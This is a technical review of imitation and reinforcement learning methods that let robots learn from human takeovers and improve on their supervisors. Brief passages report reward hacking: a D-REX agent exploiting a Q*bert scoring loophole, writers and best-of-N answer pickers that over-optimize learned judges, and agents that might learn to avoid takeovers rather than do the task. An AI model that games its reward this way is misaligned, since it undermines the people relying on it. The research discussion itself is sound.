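In their method, Learning from Delayed Interventions (LfDI), the supervisor rates how late each takeover was on a four-point scale. A 1 means the agent had made only a minor mistake, and a 4 means a crash had already happened or the supervisor couldn't prevent it. Supervisors can give these ratings after the session.

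LfDI then learns a cost c(s, a) for each action by comparing pairs of segments from the recordings. If segment i ended in a takeover and segment j didn't, i should have the higher total cost, provided that the supervisor was at least as tolerant during i as during j. The probability that i costs more is

P(i > j) = e^C(i) / (e^C(i) + e^C(j))

where C is the sum of the costs in a segment. Over many comparisons, actions that keep appearing before takeovers acquire high costs, and harmless actions that happened to be nearby don't. To keep the costs realistic, the researchers also added random noise to the supervisor's actions and trained the function to output the size of the noise.

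Human supervisors trained agents on three simulated driving tasks. On a busy highway, LfDI agents travelled 928 units on average before they crashed, failed in some other way or reached the time limit, compared with 510 for HG-DAgger and 130 for EIL. LfDI failed in 34 per cent of runs, HG-DAgger in 85 per cent and EIL in all of them. LfDI's advantage was smaller at a roundabout. At an intersection, it completed the task about as often as HG-DAgger but failed slightly less often. Accurate ratings mattered, since LfDI's highway distance fell to 706 when the researchers replaced people's own ratings with the level of delay they had asked people for.

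Zhu and colleagues also measured how delay affects copying alone, using a simulated humanoid and a program as supervisor. With equal amounts of data, HG-DAgger's reward was 4,165 with short delays, 3,714 with average ones and 3,343 with long ones.

LfDI makes better use of human judgement, but not in a way that helps the agent surpass the supervisor. The agent still copies the supervisor's actions during takeovers. The learned cost function assigns zero cost to those actions and a positive cost to any departure from them, so it would penalise the agent even for finding a better recovery.

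### Predicting the takeover

The methods so far treat a takeover as a verdict on what the agent did. In Korkmaz and Bıyık's *MILE* (2025), it is a verdict on what the supervisor expected the agent to do next, because people usually have to decide before they see the robot's next action. If the supervisor would do a_h in situation s, their model is

P(takeover) = Φ(Q(s, a_h) − the average Q(s, a) the supervisor expects from the robot − c)

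Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. The constant c is the effort of taking over. A person is more likely to step in when a robot is moving quickly towards a glass jar than a plastic one, because the expected loss is greater. They are less likely to step in when the controls are awkward, because c is higher. When the person doesn't step in, this suggests that the expected loss was smaller than the effort of taking over.

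The action values are unknown, so Korkmaz and Bıyık assume that the probability of a person choosing an action increases exponentially with its value. The difference in value between two actions then equals the difference in the logarithms of their probabilities under the supervisor's policy. This lets the system jointly learn the supervisor's policy and the supervisor's expectations of the robot from the timing of takeovers and the supervisor's actions during them, without a reward.

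In simulation, MILE's agent matched the success rate of its supervisor, a program, within ten rounds of one episode each, and then exceeded it. Most of the other methods fell short. RLIF did poorly on most tasks, probably because it had too little data for reinforcement learning. But the test favoured MILE, because the simulated supervisor used MILE's own model to decide when to take over. The paper also doesn't establish why the agent did better than its supervisor. MILE trains the agent's policy as an estimate of the supervisor's, so the agent may have done better because the estimate left out some of the supervisor's mistakes.

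On a real robot, MILE learned to put a block through a matching hole with 80 per cent success after four rounds of three episodes. Korkmaz and Bıyık then had ten people supervise the same task. Their model predicted when these people would take over better than a neural network trained on earlier takeovers, and better than always guessing that they wouldn't. However, it uses only the current situation, and the researchers note that people sometimes wait for a robot to fail in a recoverable way before they step in. It also assumes that people's expectations of the robot are accurate. A supervisor whose expectations are out of date may take over to prevent a mistake the agent has already learned to avoid.

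## Can the agent work out what the supervisor was trying to do and do it better?

A supervisor who always takes the long road may still want the most valuable route. An agent that knew this could look for that route itself, without being limited by the supervisor's driving or the timing of their takeovers. Inverse reinforcement learning attempts this by inferring a reward that would explain the supervisor's behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a given reward. The agent then tries to maximize the inferred reward.

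Whether the agent ends up better than its supervisor depends on how it explains the supervisor's actions. The simplest assumption is that the supervisor acts as well as possible. In the two-junction problem, this implies that the right turn is worth at least as much as the long road, and the long road at least as much as the short one. An agent that maximized such a reward would turn right and get 5.

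### Matching the supervisor's averages

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, did not assume that the supervisor acts perfectly. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. For driving, the features might record whether the car has just hit something and whether it is in the middle lane. The agent doesn't know the weights, which determine how much each feature matters. The return is then

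return(policy) = w₁μ₁ + w₂μ₂ + … + w_kμ_k

where w₁ is the weight of the first feature and μ₁ is the total amount of it that the policy collects in an average episode, with later steps discounted.

The algorithm keeps a list of policies and repeats two steps. It finds the weights under which the supervisor beats every policy on the list by the widest margin, then adds the best policy for those weights to the list. It stops when no weights give the supervisor a margin of more than ε. Some random mixture of the policies on the list then has almost the same feature totals as the supervisor. Since the return depends only on those totals, the mixture's return is within ε of the supervisor's, whatever the true weights are.

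The agent can therefore match the supervisor without ever learning what they want, but the same argument limits how much better it can be. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (Syed and Schapire) points out that the agent's performance is guaranteed to be close to the supervisor's, even when the supervisor does badly. DAgger's bound, in contrast, limits only how much worse the agent can be.

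### Knowing which features are good

Syed and Schapire remove the ceiling by adding one piece of knowledge, which is whether more of each feature is good or bad. They treat the problem as a game. The agent picks a policy, and an imaginary opponent picks the weights that make it look as bad as possible compared with the supervisor. The opponent can't use negative weights, because more of a good feature never lowers the reward. The value of the game is

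v* = max over policies of the min over weights of [return(policy) − return(supervisor)]

The value v* is never negative, and the agent's return is at least the supervisor's plus v*, minus a small error. If some policy collects more of every good feature than the supervisor does, v* is positive and the agent does better than the supervisor whatever the true weights are.

Suppose each return in the two-junction problem is the average of a speed score and a comfort score. The right turn scores 4 for speed and 6 for comfort, and the short road scores 9 and 11. The short road is better on both, so the agent can choose it without knowing the weights. If the short road scored 16 and 4 instead, its return would still be 10, but an opponent could make the short road look worse than the right turn by putting all the weight on comfort. To guard against this, the agent would take the right turn and get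 a return of only 5.

Syed and Schapire tested the game method on a simulated highway, with features for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. One supervisor drove fast and had 1.1 collisions per second. Abbeel and Ng's method reproduced that rate, while the game method cut it to 0.5 at the same speed. Another supervisor drove slowly and hit other cars on purpose. Abbeel and Ng's method copied this, but the game method drove at medium speed without any collisions. The game method reached the same result with no supervisor, so in that case the improvement came entirely from the features.

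An agent that doesn't know which features are good can include both a feature and its negative. But this always makes v* zero, and the agent goes back to mimicking the supervisor.

### Ranking the attempts

It would be hard to list everything that makes a towel well folded, but most people can tell which of two attempts is better. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, built T-REX ("Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation") to learn from such judgements:

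1. Someone ranks a set of demonstrations from worst to best. The main Atari video game experiments used 12 per game, which gives 66 pairs.
2. The system cuts short clips from pairs of demonstrations, and assumes that the clip from the higher-ranked one is better.
3. It trains a neural network to assign a reward to each moment, so that the better clip gets the higher total.
4. The agent uses reinforcement learning to maximize the network's reward. It never sees the true one.

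T-REX uses a network to predict the total reward of each of two clips, then converts the totals into a probability that one clip is better, using the formula that LfDI applies to costs. The network learns what distinguishes good attempts from bad ones, and an agent that does more of what made the good attempts better may beat the best of them.

The demonstrations came from programs that were still learning. In HalfCheetah, a simulated robot has to run as far as it can. The best demonstration in the strongest set covered a distance of 89.87. The T-REX agent trained on that set covered 143.40, and an agent trained on the true reward covered 199.11. When trained on the weakest set, the T-REX agent crawled like the demonstrators but went almost four times as far.

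The table shows the Atari scores, first with rankings based on the true scores and then with rankings by paid online workers who watched videos of the games.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX, true rankings | T-REX, human rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 3,457 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 253 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 0 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −13 |
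| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 66,082 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 655 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 1,005 |

With true rankings, the agent beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games. It scored nothing in Hero, a maze game with several objectives. The workers ranked between 59 and 88 per cent of pairs correctly, and with their rankings the agent still beat the best demonstration in five games. When the demonstrations came from novice human players, it beat the best of them in three of five games.

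A ranking doesn't determine how to extrapolate from it. Suppose someone ranks the right turn above the long road in the two-junction problem. The network could fit this ranking with a preference for speed, which would lead the agent to the short road, or with a preference for right turns, which wouldn't.

### Making the rankings automatically

D-REX ("Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation") does not need human rankings. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, first clone the demonstrations and then make the clone act at random some of the time. In the Atari games, they use five noise levels between 2 and 100 per cent, with 20 attempts at each. They assume that more noise means worse play, so they rank the attempts by noise level and run T-REX on them.

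The agent beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks and failed in Pong. In Q*bert, it exploited a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points. The reported scores come from the best of three training runs, and choosing that run required knowing the true reward.

The same paper gives a sufficient condition for beating the average demonstration:

return(best policy) − return(demonstrations) > ε_Φ + 2ε_R/(1 − γ)

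ε_R is the largest error in the learned reward in any situation, ε_Φ is the largest difference between the agent's feature totals and the best policy's, and γ is the discount. With γ at 0.99 and a reward error of 0.01, the last term is 2. The demonstrations must then fall short of the best policy by more than 2 plus ε_Φ. The guarantee is therefore easiest to meet when the demonstrator is poor. It applies to any method of learning the reward, but nobody can check it without knowing the true one.

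D-REX's assumption that noise lowers the return fails in the two-junction problem, because the supervisor always makes the same mistake at B and noise sometimes corrects it. If noise reverses the supervisor's choice at each junction with probability q, the average return is 5 − q + 6q². This is 5 with no noise and 6 when q is 0.5, which is random play. D-REX would wrongly rank the supervisor above random play, and the agent would learn to turn right.

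*Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) also warns that more noise may not mean worse performance in complex tasks. *SPLASH!* (2025) found that D-REX's learned reward in a long game of capture the flag was too noisy to show clearly whether a team was making progress.

All four methods need something besides the recorded behaviour:

| Method | Extra information | Can the agent beat the supervisor? |
|---|---|---|
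| Abbeel and Ng | Which features the reward depends on | Only by a small margin |
| Syed and Schapire | Those features, and whether each is good or bad | Yes |
| T-REX | A ranking of attempts | Yes |
| D-REX | The assumption that random actions make things worse | Yes |

### Separating goals from mistakes

Behaviour alone isn't enough to work out what a person wants. Mindermann and Armstrong's *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* describes a person by a reward, which is what they want, and a "planner", which turns that reward into actions and includes all their biases. Even an agent that knew exactly what the person would do in every situation couldn't separate the reward from the planner, because any reward fits the behaviour if the planner is strange enough.

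Even ordinary explanations can conflict. The supervisor in the two-junction problem turns right at A and would take the long road at B, and at least three accounts fit this perfectly:

| Where the supervisor goes wrong | What they want, from most to least | Best route for them |
|---|---|---|
| At B | Short road, right turn, long road | Left, then short |
| Nowhere | Right turn, long road, short road | Right |
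| At A | Long road, right turn, short road | Left, then long |

An agent that prefers the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour may settle on a useless one. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward and the planner. Two useless explanations are among the simplest by this measure. One is that the person wants nothing and just follows a fixed rule. The other is that they are perfectly rational and want to do exactly what they do. The program for either one is barely longer than a description of the behaviour itself.

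A realistic explanation would have to specify how strongly each bias affects each decision, so its program would probably be longer. Mindermann and Armstrong argue for this step informally, because nobody has a formal definition of a realistic explanation. They do prove that reversing both the reward and the planner produces the same behaviour from a program of about the same length, so an agent that prefers simple explanations can't distinguish what people want from what they want to avoid. In the table, this reversal turns a supervisor who errs at B into one who errs at A.

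Whatever policy the agent chooses, some reward that fits the supervisor's behaviour would make the agent's loss at least half of the worst possible loss.

In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano explains why this matters most for an agent meant to outperform people. In his "easy" version of the problem, the agent has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do in any situation. He argues that even this version has no general solution.

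To do better than the supervisor, the agent needs an account of the supervisor's mistakes, so that it knows what to do differently. Predicting the supervisor's actions more accurately doesn't help, because a perfect model would only imitate them. Accuracy also can't show whether the account of mistakes is right, since two models can predict the same actions but classify different ones as mistakes. Most methods assume that the mistakes are random. An agent can already avoid random mistakes by copying the supervisor's most common action, but it will still copy systematic errors like the one at B.

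### Where the missing information could come from

Mindermann and Armstrong don't think the problem is hopeless, but they argue that an agent needs "normative assumptions", beliefs about what people want or how they err that it can't get from observation. People must share some of these, since they often agree about each other's mistakes. Christiano is more optimistic about narrow tasks, where people act almost rationally and a simple model of their errors is roughly right. He thinks inferring goals can work for driving from one place to another but probably not for designing a city. Plugging in a cable is clearly a narrow task, and missing the socket is clearly a mistake rather than the operator's goal.

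Rankings provide some of the missing information. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that comparisons can narrow down the possible rewards more than demonstrations can. A perfect demonstration shows only that no alternative is better, while comparisons can also show which of two poor attempts is better. According to the D-REX paper, each random comparison would rule out about half of the remaining possible rewards, so seven would rule out about 99 per cent. Real comparisons are often less informative because the attempts are similar.

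But ranking is also behaviour, and a supervisor who wanted the opposite and ranked everything backwards would produce the same list. T-REX therefore still has to assume that people rank attempts honestly and competently. For someone struggling with a remote control, this is much more plausible than assuming that they act well.

Another option, used in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026), is to start with a known limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best policy. The method keeps only the rewards under which every demonstrator stays within their limit. If the demonstrators are varied enough, this can identify rewards that make the best policy optimal, even if no demonstrator comes close to it. The paper also includes constructed cases in which ranking-based methods keep a constant error and this method does not.

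However, someone has to supply the limits, and a loose limit rules out very little. If an agent knows that the supervisor in the two-junction problem falls short by at most 5, values of 10 and 0 for the short road are both still possible.

Sometimes we know why the supervisor makes mistakes. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025) assumes that the supervisor is competent but that something, such as the controls, limits what they can demonstrate. The agent ignores the supervisor's actions and uses the situations they pass through to learn what counts as progress towards the goal. It can then look for faster ways to make that progress, including ways the supervisor couldn't physically demonstrate. This method suits remote-controlled robots well, but it would not correct a supervisor who was pursuing the wrong goal.

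### When the agent optimizes too hard

Even a mostly accurate reward can fail once an agent tries to maximize it. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example with three possible outputs:

| Output | How often it appears before optimization | True quality | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Second | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
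| Third | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The learned reward correctly ranks the two common outputs. But an agent that maximizes it always chooses the third, so average quality falls from 0.74 to 0.4. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that optimization changes which outputs appear, and a reward that was accurate on the original data may be wrong about the new ones. An agent trying to beat its supervisor is especially likely to have this problem, because it has to depart from the behaviour the supervisor demonstrated.

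In *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026), when a learned checker picked the best of N candidate answers, true quality peaked at around 512 candidates and dropped to 0.10 at 2,048. When a check based on execution picked the answer instead, quality kept improving and reached 0.83.

A more accurate judge doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained language models to write stories that smaller AI judges would prefer. They measured quality with chess-style ratings, based on a larger reference judge's head-to-head comparisons. With one trained judge, the writer's rating peaked at 803 and then fell to 501. At that point, a writer trained with an untrained version of the same judge was rated 542.

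Judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate on a fixed set of human-written stories. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, judges that answered immediately produced writers with higher peak ratings. The two kinds of judge also differed in how they were trained. The ratings came from a reference judge that was also a learned model, so they may not match what people would prefer.

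These results come from text, but robots that learn from an inferred reward face the same risk. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* finds that optimizing an imperfect reward beyond some critical point often lowers true performance, and proposes a rule for stopping early that provably avoids this. An agent could overtake its supervisor before that point, but training would have to stop while the learned reward was still rising.

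### How much takeovers can add

RLIF uses takeovers directly as a reward, but an agent could instead treat each one as evidence about what the supervisor wants. In MILE's model, a takeover means that the supervisor prefers what they would do to what they expect the agent to do. In the two-junction problem, suppose the supervisor takes over as the agent starts down the long road, even though they would have gone that way themselves. This suggests that they want the short road and that their own choice at B is a mistake, which demonstrations could not have shown.

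Suppose the supervisor takes over as the agent starts down the short road. They may dislike that road, or they may want the most valuable route and wrongly believe that this isn't it. The agent can't tell from takeovers which explanation is right, because the supervisor's judgement determines when they happen. An agent that infers a reward from takeovers can correct the supervisor's mistakes in carrying out the task, but it will tend to treat their errors of judgement as part of what they want.

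Takeovers don't show which of two acceptable attempts is better, but the supervisor could show this by ranking a dozen episodes after a session. Training already produces plenty of episodes to rank.

The order of the episodes may also help. In one experiment, Brown and colleagues ranked demonstrations only by when a learning program produced them, assuming that later ones were better. The resulting HalfCheetah agent covered a distance of 154.67, about as far as the one trained with true rankings. Takeover training produces a similar series of improving agents. But if later versions have only become better at avoiding takeovers, the agent will learn to value avoiding takeovers instead of doing the task well.

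Takeovers could be most useful against over-optimization. In T-REX, people rank the demonstrations before the agent starts learning, so nobody judges the new behaviour that the learned reward encourages. A supervisor watching the agent learn can take over when it starts to exploit an error in the reward, and the system can then retrain the reward on that example. This works only if the supervisor can tell an exploit from a better way of doing the task.

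## What happens on robots when takeovers are combined with a task reward?

An agent has less need to infer what the supervisor wants if it also receives a reward for completing the task. RLIF showed that a robot arm can learn from takeovers alone. Several teams have since combined takeovers with a task reward on real robots, and some of their agents have become faster than people operating the same robot.

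### Learning from a success detector

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, trained robot arms to insert computer memory, assemble a shelf and fit a car dashboard, among other tasks. Their system, HIL-SERL, learns each task in three stages:

1. An operator drives the robot by remote control for about five minutes to collect some 200 examples of success and 1,000 of anything else. A neural network learns from these to recognize success in camera images.
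2. The operator records 20 to 30 demonstrations.
3. The robot practises. It gets a reward of 1 when the network detects success and 0 otherwise. The operator takes over when the robot gets stuck or heads for trouble, which happens often at first and less as the robot improves.

The robot learns by off-policy reinforcement learning, which can improve one policy using data that another policy produced. Each recorded step moves the estimate of an action's value towards

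r + γ × Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward for the step, γ is the discount, s′ is the next situation and a′ is what the agent itself would now do there. It doesn't matter who chose the recorded action, so the system can learn from demonstrations, takeovers and the agent's own failures. Half of each training batch comes from demonstrations and takeovers, and the other half from everything that happened during practice.

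Because the agent chooses a′, the left turn in the two-junction problem becomes worth 10 once the agent has found the short road, even if the supervisor took the long road in every recorded takeover at B. The agent still has to try the short road at least once.

Luo and colleagues compared HIL-SERL with HG-DAgger, which was trained on the same number of episodes and a similar number of takeovers but without a reward. On two tasks where takeovers were impractical, they compared HIL-SERL with behaviour cloning instead. The table shows seven of the twelve tasks, with 100 test attempts at each.

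| Task | Imitation: success | HIL-SERL: success | Imitation: time | HIL-SERL: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping a cable | 95% | 100% | 7.2 s | 4.2 s |
| Passing an object between two arms | 79% | 100% | 16.1 s | 13.6 s |
| Flipping an object in a pan | 46% | 100% | 3.9 s | 3.8 s |
| Fitting a car dashboard | 41% | 100% | 20.3 s | 8.8 s |
| Fitting the top of a shelf | 35% | 100% | 8.9 s | 2.4 s |
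| Inserting computer memory | 29% | 100% | 8.3 s | 4.8 s |
| Fitting a timing belt | 2% | 100% | 9.1 s | 7.2 s |
| Average of all tasks | 49.7% | 100% | 9.6 s | 5.4 s |

Most tasks took between one and two and a half hours of training, and the timing belt took six. A robot that fails 3 per cent of the time would still get a perfect score in about one in 20 such tests. The gap between the two kinds of trained agent is still very large, but these figures don't show how well the operator would have done.

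### How much did the takeovers contribute?

Luo and colleagues removed parts of the method on three of the tasks to see what each part added. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| What the agent learned from | Inserting memory | Fitting a dashboard | Flipping an object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Copying 200 demonstrations | 12 | 35 | 46 |
| Copying demonstrations and takeovers | 29 | 41 | not tested |
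| Reward and 200 demonstrations | 48 | 0 | 100 |
| Full HIL-SERL | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Training on reward alone never worked. A robot that moves at random almost never completes an assembly task, so its reward is almost always 0 and it can't learn which actions are better. Adding demonstrations gave the robot examples of actions that lead to reward, which was enough for it to learn to flip an object in a pan.

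On the dashboard task, the agent never succeeded without takeovers, even with 200 demonstrations, about ten times the usual number. Two arms have to grasp the part, lift it together and line up several pins, and an early mistake can leave them in a position that no demonstration covers. Takeovers brought the agent back to situations from which it could finish. But an agent that only copied the takeovers succeeded 41 per cent of the time, so the rest of the improvement needed the reward.

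Luo and colleagues also found that the agent improved faster when the operator made specific corrections and otherwise let it explore. They warn against repeatedly taking over for long stretches that end in success, because early in training this makes the agent overestimate the value of its situation.

### Why a reward for success also produces speed

A discounted reward gives an agent a reason to go faster than its operator, because a success after T steps is worth γᵀ. With a discount factor γ of 0.99 per step, finishing ten steps sooner raises the return by almost 11 per cent. The agent can find many small ways to save time by trial and error, without anyone demonstrating them.

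The discount also determines how much reliability the agent should give up for speed. At 0.99 per step, the discounted return from a success at the Ethernet robot's median pace is about 2.2 times that from a success at the human operators' median pace. The fast approach would therefore have a higher average return even if it failed half the time and the slow one never failed.

HIL-SERL's agents were both faster and more reliable than the agents that copied, so they didn't have to make this sacrifice. Speed and reliability often go together in assembly work, where fumbling with a part wastes time and can cause failure. They could conflict in a task where rushing breaks things.

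### Picking out the better actions

HIL-SERL trains a small network for one task. The robotics company Physical Intelligence wanted to improve a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Its VLA had already learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many robots. The 2026 conference version of *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues) describes the company's method, RECAP ("RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies").

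RECAP's reward is −1 for every step, with a large extra penalty if the attempt fails. A second network, the value function, learns to predict the total reward from any situation to the end. For an attempt that will succeed, this is minus the number of steps remaining. The advantage of a stretch of N steps is then

A = V(situation afterwards) − V(situation before) − N

Suppose the network predicts that 100 steps remain, and 50 steps later it predicts that 30 remain. The advantage is −30 + 100 − 50 = 20, so the robot is 20 steps ahead of the first prediction.

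A value function helps the system find the original cause of a failure. Physical Intelligence's *π*0.6* (2025) gives the example of a robot that picks up the filter holder of an espresso machine at a bad angle and then can't insert it. The attempt fails at the insertion, but an accurate value function would already drop at the grasp.

RECAP next labels each recorded movement as positive if its advantage is above a threshold and negative if it isn't. The VLA trains on all the recordings, good and bad, with the label added to its written instruction. When the robot is working, the instruction always includes the positive label. In the simplest version, the resulting policy is

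new policy(a | s) ∝ old policy(a | s) × P(positive | s, a)

where the old policy is the mixture of people and earlier agents that produced the data. Suppose this mixture used one grip 75 per cent of the time and another 25 per cent, and the label was positive for 20 per cent of the first kind and 80 per cent of the second. A plain copy would use the second grip 25 per cent of the time, but a robot that asks for positive actions would use it 57 per cent of the time.

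The method can only favour actions that are already in the data or close to them, so the robot has to keep practising to find better ones. Amin and colleagues call their approach to exploration relatively naive because it relies on randomness in the robot's behaviour and on what people do when they take over.

RECAP also labels every action in a takeover as positive, whatever the value function predicts, so this part of the method copies the supervisor as HG-DAgger does. The paper acknowledges that operators can't guarantee the best action and that interrupting the robot can be disruptive. It argues that takeovers help fix large mistakes and find solutions the robot would miss, but that the robot also needs to learn from its own successes and failures.

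The results support this division of labour. RECAP more than doubled successes per hour at making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate, compared with the same model trained on demonstrations of each task. For folding T-shirts, Amin and colleagues used no takeovers, and two rounds of 300 attempts raised successes per hour by 50 per cent. For box assembly, they used 600 unassisted attempts and 360 with takeovers in each round. Successes per hour fell after the first round, then doubled in the second. In another laundry test, the robot did worse when trained only on demonstrations and takeovers than when its unassisted attempts were also included.

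### Editing the movements of a large model

Retraining the whole VLA takes a lot of computation, about 200 hours of processor time on a high-end AI chip for each round of RECAP. Xu and colleagues, whose robot inserted the Ethernet connector, left the VLA unchanged and trained two much smaller networks alongside it. These networks need a compact description of what the robot sees, so the researchers compress the VLA's internal representation into a single short vector, the "RL token". To make sure the vector keeps the important information, they train another network to reconstruct the original representation from it.

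The VLA proposes movements, and one of the small networks edits the next fifth of a second. It learns to maximize

Q(s, a) − β × (distance between a and the proposal)²

The second term keeps the agent close to the actions the VLA proposes, and β controls how strongly. When a person takes over, the recording stores their actions in place of the VLA's proposal, so the term also pulls the agent towards what the person did. The system hides the proposal from the agent in half of the training examples so that the agent doesn't just copy it.

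The agent practises only the hardest part of each task, which lasts 5 to 20 seconds, and the operator decides when to switch from the VLA to the agent. Physical Intelligence says training on the Ethernet task took two hours, of which only 15 minutes was robot data. The VLA was already fairly reliable at plugging in a charger or an Ethernet cable, and the trained agent was about three times as fast. On a harder task, driving a small screw, the success rate rose from 20 to 65 per cent.

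The agent also learned a technique that was not in the demonstrations, according to Xu and colleagues. Near the socket, the VLA would often approach, back off, readjust and try again. The trained agent pushed the connector in with one fluid motion, and if it missed, it kept pressing and wiggled the connector until it slid in. This is one of the clearest examples on a real robot of an agent surpassing its supervisor by acting differently.

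HIL-SERL failed on the same Ethernet task. Xu and colleagues attribute this to faster control (50 actions per second instead of 10) and to the lack of a boundary around the area the robot could explore. With a single reward at the end of hundreds of steps, HIL-SERL couldn't identify which actions had led to it. Its perfect scores elsewhere therefore depended partly on a favourable set-up.

### When the corrections are poor

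An agent that stays close to the operator's actions learns quickly, but it may also keep the operator's faults. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* proposes copying people only where they act consistently. When operators hung a decorative knot on a hook, they all picked it up in much the same way, but their movements near the hook varied a lot. The method, SiLRI, sets a limit in each situation:

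distance between the agent's action and the average human action ≤ κ × spread of the human actions

Here κ is a constant. The agent maximizes Q(s, a) − λ(s) × distance². The weight λ(s) grows where the agent exceeds the limit and shrinks where it doesn't, so the reward has more influence where people are inconsistent.

On eight tasks, SiLRI reached a 90 per cent success rate in at most half the time HIL-SERL needed. On the knot task, SiLRI reached 100 per cent after an hour, while HG-DAgger's success rate fell to 40 per cent as more poor corrections were added. HIL-SERL never completed the knot task without help, probably because the robot had much more space to explore than in Luo and colleagues' experiments.

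In a test on closing a bin, removing the reward from SiLRI sharply reduced the final agent's success. Without copying, the agent learned more slowly, reaching a level of success similar to full SiLRI's about 13 minutes later.

A supervisor can be consistently wrong, though. In the two-junction problem, the supervisor takes the long road every time, so the spread in its actions is zero and SiLRI's limit would keep the agent on that road. SiLRI is better suited to correcting errors from shaky control, like those near the hook, than errors from habit.

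Poor corrections are a bigger problem on humanoid robots. In *ROVE*, an operator wearing a virtual-reality headset has to match the robot's pose before taking over its whole body and both hands. Even skilled operators often hesitate or pull a hand back before they make progress. An agent trained with HG-DAgger copied this hesitation and did worse on both tasks than an agent trained only on demonstrations.

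ROVE uses a reward like RECAP's, but it also applies the failure penalty of 500 at the moment the operator stops adjusting and begins to make progress. ROVE therefore treats everything before that moment as leading to failure and evaluates the recovery separately. In an otherwise identical test, applying the penalty at the start of the takeover instead lowered the success rate from 65 to 50 per cent.

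The value function is also designed to be optimistic. It weights outcomes better than its current prediction by τ and worse ones by 1 − τ. If half the attempts from some situation end with a return of 0 and half with 100, the ordinary average is 50, but with τ = 0.9 the estimate is 90. The higher estimate reflects what a good recovery can achieve, although it could also reflect luck rather than skill. ROVE then labels the best 30 per cent of movements as positive. Unlike RECAP, it applies the same standard to the operator's actions after the adjustment as to the robot's.

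Over three rounds, ROVE's success rate rose from 45 to 80 per cent at wiping a whiteboard and from 57 to 87 per cent at putting bread in a toaster. On average, it did better than a version of RECAP trained on the same robot data. The tests were small, with 20 attempts at the whiteboard and 30 at the toaster, so the larger gains over the rounds are more convincing than the small differences between methods.

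### Did the robots beat people?

All five systems beat agents trained by imitation. Far fewer experiments compared the robot with a person:

| System | Against an operator using remote control | Against a person working by hand |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | Not timed in the main results | Not tested |
| RECAP | Not timed in the main results | Not tested |
| RL tokens | Faster at inserting an Ethernet connector | Not tested |
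| SiLRI | Faster at inserting a USB plug and closing a bin | Not tested |
| ROVE | Not timed in the main results | Not tested |

Luo and colleagues call HIL-SERL's speed "super-human", but they compare it with the times of imitation agents. They give no measured human time, only a rough assumption that a human run takes about 10 seconds, which they used to estimate how much data they needed. Physical Intelligence was more cautious about RECAP, and described superhuman performance as something robots might eventually reach through their own experience.

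The best evidence comes from the Ethernet robot, whose median insertion time was 1.3 seconds, compared with 2.9 seconds for the expert operators. These times exclude picking up the cable, and they measure speed rather than reliability.

SiLRI's human benchmark is the average length of 20 successful demonstrations the operator recorded before training began. The robot was faster on the two precise tasks, but it needed much more practice. Even an unskilled operator could hang the knot after a few minutes, whereas the robot needed an hour.

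*Realtime-VLA V2* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares the speed of a robot, a remote-controlled demonstration and a person working by hand at folding a shirt, fitting circuit boards into a holder and latching parts into a fixture. The robot was faster than the demonstration and nearly as fast as the person. However, the researchers asked the person to handle objects the way the robot did and to keep to a comfortable pace. Someone using their fingers normally and working quickly would probably have been much faster than the robot.

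That robot learned its speed from its operators rather than from a task reward. They controlled a "throttle" while it worked, speeding it up when all seemed well and slowing it down when they expected a failure. A network learned from their choices, and the next day they started from the faster speed it had learned. The operators used their judgement to make the robot faster than they could have driven it themselves. Like SAIL, the method changes the speed of copied movements but leaves the route largely the same.

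### Who decides what counts as success?

In these experiments, the task reward still came from people. Xu and colleagues had an operator mark each attempt as a success or failure. For RECAP, human annotators judged attempts against written criteria. HIL-SERL's detector learned from examples people collected, and SiLRI's detector kept learning during training as the operator corrected its errors.

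An agent can become better than its operator even though the operator supplies the reward, because judging a result usually takes less skill than producing it. An operator who needs three seconds to insert a connector can still see whether it is in, and a clock can measure how long it took. But the agent will improve only on what the reward measures. In one RECAP experiment, the researchers adopted a stricter definition of a well-folded T-shirt, which required the collar to be centred and facing up. They laid the shirts out in a way that often made the earlier robot fail this test. After two rounds of 600 attempts under the new definition, the robot passed 97 per cent of the time.

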